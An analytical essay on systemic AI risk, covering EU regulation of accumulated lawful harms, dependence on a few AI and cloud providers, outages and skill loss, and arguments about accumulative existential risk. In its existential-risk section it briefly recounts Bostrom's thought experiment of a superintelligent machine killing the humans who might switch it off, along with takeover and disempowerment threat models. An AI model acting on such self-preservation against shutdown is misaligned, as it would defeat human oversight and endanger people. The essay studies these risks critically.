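The Digital Services Act explicitly covers discrimination, so a social network that shows well-paid job advertisements mostly to men has to examine the effect. But the Act doesn't apply to an employer's own recruitment software. The AI Act could apply to the model inside that software, though discrimination is not among the risks that the Code of Practice makes mandatory.

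The law that applies to false information depends on where the model is used. The Digital Services Act covers the risk to an election if a chatbot in a very large search engine invents a criminal conviction for a candidate, but it doesn't apply if the same model invents a court ruling in a law firm's software. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which one specialised legal tool produced false information in 17 percent of cases and another in 33 percent. Current products probably do better, but the total number of false answers can still rise. If the error rate falls from 10 to 2 percent while people ask twenty times as many questions, they get four times as many false answers, an increase that a provider comparing only error rates would miss.

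A judge who finds an invented ruling can strike it out. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), mentions such a case in the High Court in London, where a barrister's filings contained fabricated citations. But as such cases accumulate, judges and opposing lawyers must check every citation, including those from lawyers who never use AI.

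Environmental damage is the most familiar kind of accumulated harm. If one chatbot answer uses 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, a billion people who each ask ten questions a day use about 1.1 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 300,000 European homes. Each question uses a negligible amount, and even the total is modest for a billion people. The indirect effects may be larger. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish AI's direct use of energy, water and materials from the damage AI causes by changing how other industries work. For instance, software that makes oil cheaper to extract could raise emissions that measurements of data centres' electricity use would miss.

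They also warn of rebound effects, in which greater efficiency leads to more use. If the energy per answer halves and the number of answers triples, consumption rises by half. Google's total emissions were 51 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019 despite gains in efficiency, although this figure covers the whole company, not just AI. Schön and colleagues concede that the wider effects are hard to quantify. Their evidence, a literature review and six interviews, can show how damage might spread but not how much there is.

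Hacker and colleagues' argument that the AI Act covers environmental damage is also weaker than it looks. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, but energy use depends on a model's size, design and number of users. An efficient new model can be more capable than an old one and use less electricity. A provider could therefore argue that the damage comes from the volume of computing rather than the model's capabilities.

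### Lawful effects as a blind spot

Kommerskollegium argues that EU law fails to address effects that are lawful in each case but harmful in total. It groups them into three kinds, which are distorted information, lasting changes in how people interpret information, and influence on what they choose. A shopping site may detect that a customer responds to urgent offers and show her more of them, along with loans to pay for them, and fewer price comparisons and critical reviews. Each offer is legal, but millions of customers may buy and borrow more than they otherwise would.

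According to Kommerskollegium, existing laws miss small harms that add up because they focus on defective products, illegal content or identifiable victims. The AI Act prohibits manipulation only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Responsibility is also divided between market surveillance authorities, which check products, and platform regulators, which supervise services. No authority has a clear mandate to watch for long-term effects on society.

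Kommerskollegium compares this to the early regulation of chemicals. EU laws first dealt with particular substances and hazards, which was not enough when people were exposed to many chemicals at once. The EU then adopted REACH, a broader system that covers risks across a substance's uses and life cycle. The comparison is useful but limited, because there is no common unit for adding up five platforms' influence on opinions, as there is for measuring the concentration of a chemical in blood.

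The analysis overstates the gap for very large platforms, where the Digital Services Act already covers lawful content and design features such as infinite scrolling. The gap exists mainly for smaller services, AI products outside platforms, and the combined effect of several companies.

Kommerskollegium also says that the evidence is stronger than people often acknowledge. It cites a 2012 study by Bond and colleagues, who showed 61 million Facebook users a message about voting on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. They estimated that the message produced about 340,000 additional votes, most of them cast by friends of the people who saw it. This is good evidence that a tiny effect on each person can add up, since the extra votes equal only about half a percent of the number of recipients. But the message used no AI, and higher turnout is not a harm. The later experiments on Facebook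 and Instagram, by contrast, found no significant effect on polarisation. Kommerskollegium concedes that researchers still dispute the size of filter bubbles and that evidence of effects on trade is limited.

It recommends that regulators treat recommender systems and addictive design as central systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, enforce the AI Act's ban on manipulation consistently, and get better access to data. It proposes no new legislation. These measures are a sensible first step for platforms, but they would leave no one responsible for the combined effect of many companies.

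### Does "society as a whole" have a limit?

Smuha and Kommerskollegium want the law to protect society's interests as well as individual rights, and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk already mentions "society as a whole". Critics object that harm to society is a category with no limit. Television, supermarkets and cheap flights have changed society through millions of lawful choices. If every gradual change can count as a harm, a company can't know what its duties are, and a government can call any opinion it dislikes a risk to society.

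In its comparison of legal systems, Kommerskollegium describes China as the power most able to act against lawful but socially harmful content, and attributes this to centralised state control that is incompatible with democratic values. Hacker and colleagues report the criticism that vague duties on systemic risk leave room for political pressure and may create only an appearance of control.

A narrower approach would start from particular interests. Smuha names equality, democracy and the rule of law, which constitutions already protect and courts have interpreted for decades. Kommerskollegium recommends that regulators focus on identifiable mechanisms, such as a recommender that optimises for time spent, rather than abstract ideas of power. Together these suggest a workable test. A regulator should have to name the protected interest, the mechanism that damages it and a measurement that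 could prove the regulator wrong. The case against the shopping site might pass this test if household debt rose more among its users than among similar people elsewhere, but a general complaint that AI makes culture shallower would not.

A company must be able to tell in advance what the law forbids, so a category as vague as harm to "society as a whole" is a poor basis for a fine. The vagueness is a much weaker objection to collecting data on such harm or commissioning a study of it.

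### Measuring erosion

Smuha accepts that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but points out that it can be broken into parts. The World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index already does this for whole countries. But a country's score changes for many reasons, from corruption trials to changes of government, so it could hardly show the effect of one authority's software.

Indicators closer to the decisions would be more useful. For an authority that uses AI, they could include how often officials overrule the software, how long they spend on each case, how many people appeal and how many appeals succeed. In the Dutch compensation scheme, for example, about a third of the recognised victims (some 14,740 of 43,753) did not qualify after the first, quicker check and were recognised only after a full review in which they could tell their story.

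Appeals alone can mislead, because a fall in their number may mean that decisions have improved or that people have given up. A yearly random audit avoids this problem. Experienced officials could decide 1,000 randomly chosen cases again from scratch, without seeing the software's recommendation. If the share of wrong decisions rose from 5 to 8 percent between audits, comparing the two samples would detect the increase about 80 percent of the time.

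Detecting a slow decline requires a fixed baseline. If errors increase by half a percentage point a year, samples of this size will rarely show a clear change from one year to the next, and an authority that always compares its results with last year's could miss the trend indefinitely. After six years, the error rate would be three percentage points higher than in the first year, which the audit would probably detect. To find out whether the software caused the increase, the authority could roll it out in some offices a year or two before others and compare their error rates.

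## Structural dependence on AI

A society or sector is structurally dependent on a service when it can neither do without it nor replace it in reasonable time. Like accumulated harm, this dependence can build up through small, lawful steps, but most of these steps make people better off. The extent of the dependence is a matter of what would stop without the service, how long a replacement would take, and whether people can still do the work themselves.

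Suppose an insurer receives 2,000 claims a day and employs 200 people who can each settle ten a day by hand. It then buys an AI system that settles claims under their supervision. If the system fails for five working days in its first year, the staff go back to settling claims by hand and keep up. By the fifth year, the insurer has kept only 20 of them. Another five-day failure would now leave 9,000 claims unsettled, and hiring and training new staff would take months.

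While the system works, customers in the fifth year get their money sooner than they did before, and the insurer spends less. Dependence does no damage while the service runs, so there is no incident to report. When a service does fail, the incident report describes the failure and not the dependence. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes the outage as limited because it affected a commercial service rather than critical infrastructure. But the same outage could be trivial for a student and serious for a hospital that had given up its manual procedures.

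### Reliance that leaves a choice

Modern societies can't do without electricity either, but few people regard that as a loss of freedom. Current from any power station works in any socket, so a household can change its supplier without replacing its appliances. Hospitals have generators, and governments can change the rules of supply.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that delegating work to AI does not in itself disempower people, as long as they keep real decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By this standard, people who depend on AI lose the power to choose otherwise when they have these options formally but cannot use them in practice.

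AI models are less interchangeable than electricity from different suppliers. A company that has written its instructions, tests and connected software for one model must redo some of that work to switch to another. Schön and colleagues count such path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives more expensive, among the mechanisms that amplify AI's environmental risks. Path dependence applies equally to a hospital or an insurer that uses AI.

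An insurer that could switch AI providers in a day on its own might not find enough spare capacity if its whole industry had to switch at once. If a provider with 40 percent of the market fails and all its customers move to the remaining providers, those providers must suddenly handle two-thirds more work (40/60).

### Few suppliers at several levels

Companies that use AI depend on a chain of suppliers, and a few firms dominate each level. The table gives approximate shares. Those for AI chips, cloud services and language models are from 2025. Synergy Research Group estimated the cloud shares, and the language model shares come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic.

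| Level | Leading suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML | All |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC | About 90% |
| AI chips for data centres | Nvidia | About 80% or more |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 29%, 20%, 13% |
| Business spending on access to language models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 40%, 27%, 21% |

The shares understate the dependence, because a customer who buys from two model providers may still rely on one chip maker or one data centre. A provider may also rely on a rival. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the data centre's capital cost at 12.9 billion dollars and its computing power at the equivalent of 276,000 Nvidia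 H100 chips.

Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX under what Musk has described as a 180-day lease that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice (The Next Web, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Musk's company built the data centre in 122 days, which is faster than usual for the industry, so Anthropic could lose the capacity sooner than even a very fast builder could replace it. Musk also reserved the right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) calls this a new form of supply chain risk. Losing Colossus 1 would probably slow Anthropic's services rather than end them, because the company also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Microsoft (ITPro).

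### The Amazon outage of October 2025

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost access to DynamoDB, a widely used database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the disruption lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes.

The failure began with two copies of a program that updates DynamoDB's entry in the domain name system, the internet's address book. One copy was running unusually late and replaced the newest entry with a much older one. It had checked at the start that its version was newer, but that was no longer true. The other copy had just finished its own update and was deleting outdated versions, including the one now in use. This left the entry empty, and the software could not repair it.

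Engineers restored the entry at 2:25 a.m., less than a fifth of the way through the outage. The rest of the delay came from other AWS systems. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers needs DynamoDB to stay in contact with them. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers needed to reconnect that attempts timed out, rejoined the queue and held up the others. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited the incoming work and restarted machines, and by 5:28 a.m. customers could start new servers again.

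Many of the new servers then had no network connection because of a backlog of settings. Automatic health checks wrongly flagged working equipment as faulty and removed it from service, until engineers turned off part of the mechanism at 9:36. Full recovery took until 2:20 p.m.

An Amazon Web Services outage affected Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat, among other services, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). The failure was a cascade inside Amazon and a common shock for its customers. Servers that were already running kept working, and customers who kept copies of their database in other regions could still use them. But customers could not file support requests for almost three hours. A defect also stopped some users of Amazon's data warehouse in every region from running queries, because the software relied on a system in Northern Virginia.

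### Three rival models on one morning

The outage of 3 September 2026 was probably the year's most serious among model providers, because it hit three competitors at once. Claude and Grok began to fail at about 6:30 a.m. Pacific time, and ChatGPT followed at 7:43. Grok was down for three and a half hours, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Claude's problems ended at 9:16.

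Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated from the companies' records that all three were affected at the same time for 93 minutes. This figure probably overstates the overlap because it treats OpenAI's disruption as continuous. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed a routing error after 34 minutes and later recorded a second period of errors.

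OpenAI (2026) describes a longer outage on 23 July, which affected some users for 6 hours and 42 minutes. Network maintenance at an infrastructure provider failed, and the provider's automatic defences against attacks then disrupted traffic a second time. Customers could still use Claude or Gemini that day.

The cause of the September overlap is unclear. SpaceXAI blamed its Memphis computing centre and apologised to unnamed "compute partners". Anthropic rents computers from SpaceXAI at that centre, so a common shock could plausibly explain the Grok and Claude failures, although Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure problem. Some users suggested that ChatGPT then failed because people switched to it from the other two, which would be a cascade. OpenAI's account of a routing error doesn't support that, and none of the companies has linked the incidents.

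Over the 90 days to early September, ChatGPT was down for about 8 hours and Claude for about 13, according to Notebookcheck. If their outages were independent, both would be down at once for an average of about three minutes in 90 days (8 × 13/2,160 hours). An overlap of half an hour or more would therefore be rare by chance, though less rare than this average suggests if outages cluster in busy working hours.

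A second provider is useful only if a customer can move to it. Ticong points out that software tied to one provider needs switching rules set up in advance. She suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow to see whether employees can finish the task with the fallback. This test would also show a firm how dependent it has become.

### The case for central services

Large shared services are often more reliable than what they replace. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* notes that DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, had such a good record that engineers often needed a reason not to use it. If a thousand firms each lose 40 hours a year to failures of their own servers, moving to a shared service that fails for 10 hours a year cuts their combined loss from 40,000 hours to 10,000. During the AWS outage, Amazon's engineers took 50 minutes to find the fault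 in DynamoDB's address, and few firms could have found it as quickly.

AI services may be improving too. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* cites figures showing that median daily user complaints about ChatGPT fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, even as use grew. Complaints about Claude rose sharply over a similar period, partly because many more people were using it.

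According to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT was available 99.6 percent of the time and Claude 99.4 percent. Both were far less reliable than electricity, which the average German customer lost for about twelve minutes in 2024. But both were available for far more of the week than the insurer's claims handlers, who work 40 of its 168 hours.

The argument is right on average, but it leaves out the extra damage when everyone loses a service at once. This matters most where neighbours would otherwise help each other, as with the hospitals that share a model. Reliability also weakens the motive to prepare. A firm whose servers fail every month keeps its paper forms and knows how to use them, while a firm that has had no failure for five years can hardly justify the cost of doing so.

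Outages so far have been too short to show how much damage dependence on AI could do. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) cites losses of about 5.4 billion dollars, which the world economy absorbed easily. Nobody knows how the damage would grow if a major AI service stopped for a month.

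### Doctors without their assistant

How well people could manage in such a month depends on what they can still do without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. From then on, the centres randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without AI, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed these examinations.

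Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjusting for differences between patients, such as age and sex.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the comparison between the two periods was not randomised. Random assignment began only when the AI was introduced, so the comparison cannot rule out a seasonal change or a different mix of patients. The interval also matches a calculation that treats all 1,443 examinations as independent, although the same 19 doctors performed them. It would probably be wider if the calculation allowed for some doctors changing more than others.

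Detection rates fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. This surprised the researchers, but chance would also produce this pattern, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

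If the effect is real, it may be a change of habit more than a loss of skill. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk suspected over-reliance was partly responsible. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma, and the doctors kept practising without AI throughout. They may have searched less actively because they were used to the software doing it. The study did not test whether their detection rate would recover.

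*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of such a decline, so the result has yet to be replicated. The trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* has a stronger design, following doctors forward in time and using a measure from Norway's national registry. Using AI during training may also have different effects from using it later. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees taught with AI did better in their later examinations, but the study included only six doctors.

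Even a real decline would not make the software harmful on balance. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1 percent of patients with AI and 46.6 percent without it, though some studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on the benefit. If AI raises detection by 12.5 points when it runs and past use lowers it by 6 points when it doesn't, patients gain on average as long as AI runs in at least about a third of examinations. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two countries with very different detection rates. The loss would fall on patients examined during an outage or at a hospital that had cancelled its contract.

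### The money behind AI

An AI service can also stop because its provider runs out of money, and a provider's financial trouble can hurt people who have never used its models. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's computing commitments at about 1.4 trillion dollars over eight years. That averages 175 billion dollars a year, while OpenAI's annualized revenue was then a little over 20 billion. Such plans require rapid growth or steady new investment.

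Some of that investment comes from the companies that sell the computing. Suppose a cloud company invests 10 billion dollars in an AI laboratory, which spends the money on renting the cloud company's servers. The laboratory looks well funded, and the cloud company reports 10 billion in extra sales, which may raise its share price, but the funding and the sales are the same 10 billion. If the laboratory can't raise more, the cloud company loses a customer and the value of its investment at the same time. If the cloud company borrowed to build the data centre that houses the servers, its lenders may lose money too.

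In the August 2026 letter that put cyber risk first, Andrew Bailey of the Financial Stability Board also described the prices of AI-related assets as elevated. According to Randall, the Board warned that cross-investment between AI companies and large cloud providers could amplify a fall in prices. It was also concerned about borrowing by investors, including private individuals. Bailey wrote that leverage can reinforce a rising market but "can also intensify declines". Funds that bought AI shares with borrowed money may have to sell while prices are falling, just as banks do when they sell assets to restore their capital ratios.

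Ordinary savers are exposed as well. At the end of 2025, seven large technology companies that were investing heavily in AI, or selling to companies that were, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 index. If their shares fell by 30 percent and all others stayed the same, a pension fund that tracks the index would lose about 10 percent of its value.

Financial firms also depend on AI as users. Randall cites a report by two Canadian regulators showing that the share of financial institutions using AI rose from about 30 percent in 2019 to 50 percent in 2023, with 70 percent projected for 2026. The US brokerage regulator FINRA also issued warnings in 2026, about poor data, bias and the supervision of AI-written messages rather than share prices.

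The data centres and models would survive a crash. After the dot-com crash of 2000, other companies used the fibre-optic cables that bankrupt firms had laid. A buyer could likewise keep a failed laboratory's model running, but might raise the price or drop unprofitable customers. AI chips also go out of date much faster than cables. Even if the model still passed every safety test, a few weeks between the failure and the sale could do serious harm to the insurer with 20 claims handlers.

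### What EU law asks of an indispensable provider

The AI Act imposes few duties on a provider whose model is safe but indispensable. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk partly because many businesses use it, and the provider must then protect it against cyberattacks. But no article requires the provider to keep the model available, to give notice before withdrawing it or to help customers find a substitute.

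The general duty to mitigate systemic risks arguably fills this gap. A model is hardest to replace when older ones can't do the same work, so the danger of losing it could be specific to its high-impact capabilities. An outage also spreads across the value chain to every product built on the model. But Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, release or use, and this harm comes from the model becoming unavailable. A provider could also answer that its customers chose to depend on it.

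The duty to report serious incidents would not cover most outages either. Under the Act, a disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is serious and irreversible. A three-hour outage is neither, unless it leads to something worse, such as a death.

Other EU laws deal with parts of the problem. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires cloud companies to plan for business continuity, though it does not specifically list model providers. In finance, EU authorities oversee critical technology suppliers directly. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. Customers can be required to give at most two months' notice, and the move should normally take no more than 30 days after that. These rules help customers move their data, but they can't ensure that another model will respond in the same way or that there is enough spare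 capacity for a whole industry to switch.

The law also does little to address the loss of skills. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard its output or stop it, and that they know about the danger of over-reliance. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to competent people. Neither article requires a hospital to check periodically how well its doctors work without the software. A doctor may therefore be free to switch the software off but treat the patient less well without it.

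Dependence also weakens the Commission's strongest sanction. The Commission can restrict a dangerous model or have it withdrawn from the market, but if hospitals and insurers had no substitute, the order would cause an outage. Such an order would be less disruptive if the model were easier to replace, but the AI Act gives providers no reason to make their models easier to replace.

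## Accumulated disruption as a path to existential catastrophe

An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. None of the harms described so far comes close. The Amazon outage lasted less than a day, and the Netherlands still had working courts and ministries after the benefits scandal. But some researchers argue that many smaller harms could together weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived destroys it permanently.

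### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A permanent dictatorship could therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

Most writing on AI and existential risk describes a sudden event. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, people ask a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills the humans who might switch it off and turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that together are bad.

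Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this picture the decisive hypothesis. She also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

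In the decisive hypothesis, one system reaches almost every part of society with nothing to slow it down, while in the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems each disrupt some part of society and amplify one another's effects. But Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis also ends with a triggering event, and Ord's phrase describes only the catastrophe itself, so someone could accept his definition and still believe that decades of damage had made the decisive event possible. The practical difference is in prevention, because controlling the most powerful AI systems would not stop damage from ordinary ones from accumulating.

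### The scenario for 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a scenario she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By 2040, AI assistants and connected devices are part of almost everything people do, and several problems have grown up around them:

- Fake images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
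- Criminals control networks of household devices and use them to attack power and communication systems, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
- Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, so people censor themselves.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth.

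An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that automated trading had already made unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in health care and communications make more errors under the unusual conditions. Each country is busy with its own crisis, so countries don't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

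The damage passes between economic, political and military systems, often in feedback loops. For example, a government that fears unrest increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.

This scenario is a thought experiment, not a forecast, and an imperfect example of accumulation. Kasirzadeh writes that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a fragile society, but the attack in her scenario hits three continents at once and might cause a catastrophe in a healthy society too. The scenario supports her hypothesis only if the world of 2025 would have recovered from the same attack.

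### The argument in five premises

The reasoning behind the accumulative hypothesis has five premises:

1. AI causes many disruptions, none of which is existential.
2. These disruptions damage society's resilience faster than people repair it.
3. Resilience has a threshold below which a severe shock leads to collapse.
4. Such a shock arrives after resilience has fallen below the threshold.
5. The collapse is permanent.

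If all five are true, AI can contribute to an existential catastrophe even if no AI system ever threatened to cause one. This could happen without anyone being at fault, since the disruptions could be lawful and the shock could be a solar storm. Kasirzadeh's scenario, however, does involve wrongdoing by criminals and propagandists, as well as a deliberate attack.

In an invented example, a society's resilience starts at 100 points. Each year, AI-related disruptions remove 6 points and repairs restore 4, for a net loss of 2. The society can survive a month-long blackout if it has at least 40 points. After ten years it has 80 and would recover. After thirty years it has only 40, and any later the same blackout would be fatal. If repairs restored 6 points a year, resilience would stay at 100 and the blackout would never become fatal.

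An inquiry after the collapse could easily blame the blackout alone, because a loss of 2 points a year would be easy to miss.

When the society reaches the threshold depends on the small difference between yearly damage and yearly repair, and nobody can measure either well. If each estimate could be off by 20 percent, the true damage is between 4.8 and 7.2 points a year and the true repair is between 3.2 and 4.8. The net loss is therefore between 0 and 4 points a year, so the society could reach the threshold in as little as 15 years, or never.

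The rates probably won't stay constant either. Damage may grow as a society weakens, for instance because people who no longer trust their bank's messages are harder to warn about fraud. Repair may also grow as people notice the problems. The table shows what happens if each point already lost causes 0.05 points of extra damage a year, prompts 0.1 points of extra repair a year, or does both.

| Assumption | When resilience falls below 40 |
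|---|---|
| Constant damage of 6 and repair of 4 | Just after 30 years |
| Damage grows as resilience falls | After about 19 years |
| Repair grows as resilience falls | Never, because resilience settles at 80 |
| Both grow | Never, because resilience settles at 60 |

In the third row, resilience stops falling once society has lost 20 points, because the extra repair (0.1 × 20) then equals the original gap of 2 points. Even a much weaker response would keep resilience above 40, as long as each lost point prompts more than a thirtieth of a point of extra repair a year and damage doesn't grow. The accumulative hypothesis therefore holds only if society hardly responds to the damage, or if damage causes further damage faster than people respond.

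### Whether societies repair the damage

Grok's images, Robodebt and the outages of 2025 and 2026 make it easy to accept that AI causes many lesser disruptions. It is much less clear whether these disruptions reduce resilience overall, because AI also helps defenders find software flaws and may help doctors find tumours, and nobody has calculated the net effect.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh underestimates how strongly people will react. Her scenario, he says, includes only feedback that makes risks worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects strikes, political movements and new rules, and points out that creative workers have already gone on strike over AI. He also thinks the decline is unlikely to happen at the same speed worldwide, because the EU's social security and labour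 protections may absorb job losses that cause unrest elsewhere.

The criticism is right about the scenario, but it overstates the case against the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, and she assumes that a society can correct itself at first but becomes less able to as the damage mounts. Her argument depends on this assumption, but she gives little evidence for it.

Jedlička's own examples show that resistance does not always repair harm. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but the direct effects were often short-lived. He also thinks AI could divide societies into people whose income depends on it and people who have lost work or autonomy because of it. Violent conflict between these groups would cause more damage. He uses the term "social singularity" for a rupture in society caused by the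 expectation of superintelligent AI. This rupture could come before the technology exists.

Aviation, nuclear energy and medicine offer a more encouraging precedent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that all three developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards, but add that this proves only that improvement is possible, because institutions can improve and still fall behind. Repair can also be slow. The Dutch tax office's harsh practices ended in 2019, but the compensation scheme was still assessing victims years later.

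Resilience can also decline without any disruption that people would notice and want to repair. Schön and colleagues describe how AI can remove the diversity and spare capacity that protect a system, because both look inefficient in the short term. Suppose farmers in a region grow five crops, and software correctly advises them all to switch to the most profitable one. Their incomes rise every year until a disease destroys that crop. A food security expert whom the researchers interviewed saw the same danger in relying too heavily on any one technique.

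Such losses would be hard to prevent by restricting the models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which adopts the accumulative definition, points out that the capabilities behind this kind of risk are largely desirable. Most of the effort would therefore have to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their basic needs. Providers can do little of this, so the rate of repair depends mainly on governments.

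### Whether disruptions combine and reach a threshold

Disruptions can add up without affecting one another, as in the example, where the loss is a constant 6 points a year. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the expected total loss from several disruptions is the sum of their expected losses, whether or not the disruptions are connected. A connection changes the total only if it changes the individual losses. For example, a failed phone network may delay the crews who repair power lines, and the longer blackout then keeps the phones down.

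The same failed phone network could also disable the emergency plans of a hospital and a water company, if both rely on mobile phones to call in staff.

Kasirzadeh's examples of interaction are plausible, but she has not measured any of them. Evidence on one of the suspected loops is mixed, since large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of feeds on polarisation. The loss of trust in her scenario would need stronger causes than those experiments detected, or much more time.

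The idea of a threshold comes from research on ecosystems, the climate and networks, where gradual change can lead to an abrupt shift. In a 2010 model by Buldyrev and colleagues, two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communication system that controls it, collapse more easily than either would alone. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that applying this result to real infrastructure requires evidence about its dependencies and safeguards. A whole society may not have a single threshold. It could have strong hospitals and weak banks, and a shock to one might not cause the other to fail.

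A suitable shock is easier to imagine, because pandemics, wars and solar storms happen with or without AI. If the chance of a severe enough one is 2 percent each year, the chance of at least one in fifty years is about 64 percent.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her hypothesis is too complex to help predict or prevent anything. She replies that complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to thresholds and early warning signs. This is a good reason to monitor society's resilience, but it doesn't make the hypothesis more likely to be true. Without a measurable prediction, almost any bad news could seem to confirm it.

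Ecologists have found that some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If the accumulative hypothesis is correct, hospitals, payment systems and power grids might likewise take longer to recover from outages than they did from similar outages ten years earlier. If recovery times stayed the same or fell while AI spread, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

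### From collapse to a permanent loss

The last premise is the weakest, because a terrible collapse need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki, whose analysis appeared in October 2026, ask that any argument about existential risk identify a permanent endpoint and explain how events would reach it. They allow three:

- extinction, meaning that no humans are left alive;
- irreversible collapse, meaning that survivors can never restore a viable civilisation;
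- permanent disempowerment, meaning that people lose influence over civilisation's course and any realistic way to regain it.

Evidence of severe disruption does not establish any of these. People live in different places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. A society that has not recovered after fifty years may still recover later. If a catastrophe killed 99.9 percent of humanity, about eight million people would survive, which is within the range of estimates for the world's population before farming.

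Grey and Segerie make a similar distinction. They call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential only if humanity could never recover its full potential. They count the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe's people, as catastrophic. They also cite a 2020 analysis in which Rodriguez concludes that a permanent collapse is possible but extremely improbable.

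Sienicki and Sienicki separate the probabilities in a way that shows how much depends on this last step:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given a catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives each of the first four premises a 70 percent chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 24 percent (0.7^4). If 5 percent of such catastrophes lead to a permanent loss, the existential risk from this path is 1.2 percent. If only one in a thousand does, it is 0.024 percent. Two people could therefore agree on the first four premises and still differ fiftyfold about the existential risk. The last term of the equation covers outcomes such as a gradual loss of human influence, which may happen without a collapse.

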